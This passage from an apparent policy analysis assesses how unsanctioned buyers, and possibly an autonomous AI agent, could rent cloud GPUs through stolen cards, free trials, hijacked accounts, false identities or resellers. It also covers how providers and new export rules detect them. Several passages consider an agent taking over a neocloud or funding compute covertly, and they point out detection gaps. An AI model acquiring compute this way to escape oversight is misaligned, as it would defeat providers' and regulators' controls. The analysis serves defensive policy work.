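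The buyer may respond by opening accounts faster, but that costs money. The middle price for a ready-made AWS account in DomainTools' survey was $45. At that price, an account costs $1.50 a day if it lasts 30 days and $15 a day if it lasts three, not including the cost of computing.

This arithmetic is unfavorable to a buyer who regularly loses accounts, but it doesn't affect one who keeps the same account all year.

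### Five kinds of buyer

The table compares five ways an unsanctioned buyer might obtain compute. The last column rates the public evidence on how well providers detect each one.

| Buyer | Signals that remain | Closest case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stolen cards | Cards shared between accounts, large quota requests, cardholders' complaints, failed charges | Ho Jun Jia | Good on what failed, but only for very large frauds |
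| Uses free trials | Phone numbers, cards and behaviour shared between accounts | PurpleUrchin | Good on the number of accounts, poor on how long each lasted |
| Hijacks accounts | Unusual sign-ins, new regions or machines, sudden spending, the customer's complaint | OpenAI's models on Modal | Many cases, but few with dates |
| Pays in full under a false identity | Identity checks, GPU quota requests, links between accounts, a workload that doesn't fit the customer's story | The accounts that copied Claude | Weak |
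| Buys through a reseller | The reseller's own checks, patterns across its customers, outside complaints | RedVDS and Funnull | Fair when customers harm others, weak otherwise |

Paying with a stolen card gives the provider the most chances to notice the fraud, because the cardholder has a strong reason to complain. Ho still obtained millions of dollars of computing, but he used the name of an established AWS customer and, according to US prosecutors, had an agreement to pay later. A buyer without those advantages would find it much harder to get hundreds of GPUs before the card stopped working.

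Free trials are a poor way to obtain AI compute if the provider controls GPU quotas. At $2.74 an hour per H100, Google's $300 credit would run two H100s for a little over two days, so running one copy of the 122-billion-parameter model on them would take about 13 trials a month. PurpleUrchin could open that many GitHub accounts within minutes, so the starting GPU quota is probably a more useful check on this buyer than anything at sign-up.

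A buyer who uses hijacked accounts may not need GPUs at all. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes two cases from the security company Wiz in which intruders had stolen credentials for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. In one case they made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and in the other about 1.7 million in 13 hours. The AI output from both cases was worth roughly $100,000 at list prices, enough to rent two H100s for about two years. Bills that large give victims a strong reason to act, so an intruder who wants compute for months has to use much less at a time or keep finding new victims.

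The accounts used to copy Claude are only partly comparable to a paying buyer using a false identity, because Anthropic found them through patterns across many accounts, and such a buyer may have only one. We can't tell from the published cases whether there are many of these single-account buyers or almost none.

Using a reseller makes any of these methods harder to detect. RedVDS and Funnull were discovered through the harm their customers caused, but someone running a model privately might cause none.

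### If the buyer pays

This record can be read in two ways. On the pessimistic reading, a buyer who pays every invoice removes the signal that seems to have mattered most in three of the cases. AWS suspended Ho after it couldn't get payment, Parks's provider cited nonpayment, and Amazon said Funnull never paid. If the payment method is genuine, there is also no cardholder to complain and no chargeback. The provider then has only identity checks, quota requests and the workload to go on, and AI work looks much the same whoever is doing it.

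On a more optimistic reading, paying makes a buyer easier to trace. The buyer needs money before renting anything, and moving money creates records. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, Parks moved his mining proceeds through cryptocurrency exchanges, an NFT marketplace, an online payment provider and bank accounts. He also split up transactions to avoid reporting rules, but prosecutors could still describe where the money went. In Ho's case, the Singapore Police Force searched bank accounts and financial records. A paying customer also adds to the provider's own records every month. Anyone who wants a lot of GPUs will probably also have to explain the request to one of the provider's employees.

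An AI system acting alone would have particular trouble paying for compute. Two H100s at $2.74 an hour each cost nearly $4,000 a month. An agent that raised this money by mining on stolen machines would have to misuse more than $200,000 of computing every month, given Sysdig's ratio of $53 of computing for each dollar of Monero. That would attract far more attention than using the stolen machines directly. This rules out only mining as a source of money, and an agent might have others, including a person willing to pay.

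These financial records help only if somebody looks at them. Investigators traced the payments in the Parks and Ho cases because providers had already lost millions, and they may never investigate if the provider has lost nothing.

Human review also has a mixed record, as the Parks and Ho cases show. A buyer who offers to pay in advance might face fewer questions, since the provider wouldn't need to assess their credit. The provider may also not consider the order large. Renting 240 H100s at $2.74 an hour each costs about $474,000 a month. CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, reported $2.58 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so this customer would account for about $1 in every $1,800 of its revenue.

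The pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth for a buyer who wants two GPUs, because the order is too small to justify much investigation and many honest customers place similar ones. The optimistic reading is more plausible for hundreds of GPUs, because the buyer must pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a month and explain what the machines are for. But that reading depends on the provider checking the explanation independently, a step that failed in the known cases.

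Providers could test whether larger requests draw more scrutiny by using undercover accounts that pay on time and request different numbers of GPUs, and recording which requests led someone to look into the customer's identity. If a request for 200 GPUs got no more scrutiny than a request for two, that would be evidence against the optimistic reading.

### Changes since the summer of 2026

Most of the changes that companies have announced since July concern break-ins. OpenAI promised stronger protections and monitoring when it tests its models. More than 100 technology and financial companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, called for a stronger defence against attacks that use AI. Among the neoclouds, Nebius added security controls and brought in CrowdStrike to help protect its infrastructure. CoreWeave pointed to its controls on access, networks and encryption but didn't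 say which were new.

Break-ins have continued. Nvidia reported that Brev, its cloud platform for developers, had unauthorised activity from October 4 to 20. The intruders may have obtained keys to customers' machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. Wiz counted at least nine AI developer platforms with security incidents in October, and said the attackers were looking for stored credentials that gave access to AI services.

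Sutskever fears an agent taking over a neocloud. Better security makes that harder, but it does little about an agent or a person who signs up as a customer.

The US government has moved further towards checking who customers are. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That could help a provider that already has suspicions, but it wouldn't require anyone to look for unsanctioned buyers.

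The Commerce Department's rule of November 19 is stricter. As the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it narrows the gap that let Chinese organisations rent chips they couldn't import. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give organisations in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers organisations based elsewhere with owners in those countries. Suppliers must ask whether the customers of relevant foreign data centres fall into these groups. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt or treat the sale as needing a licence. This puts pressure on intermediaries to identify their customers, even if they would prefer not to.

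However, the rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. That is more than either Parks's or Ho's total would have kept running. Whether the rule applies also depends on where customers are and who owns them. An American using a false name to rent 50 GPUs would fall outside it, and so would an AI agent with no connection to the listed countries.
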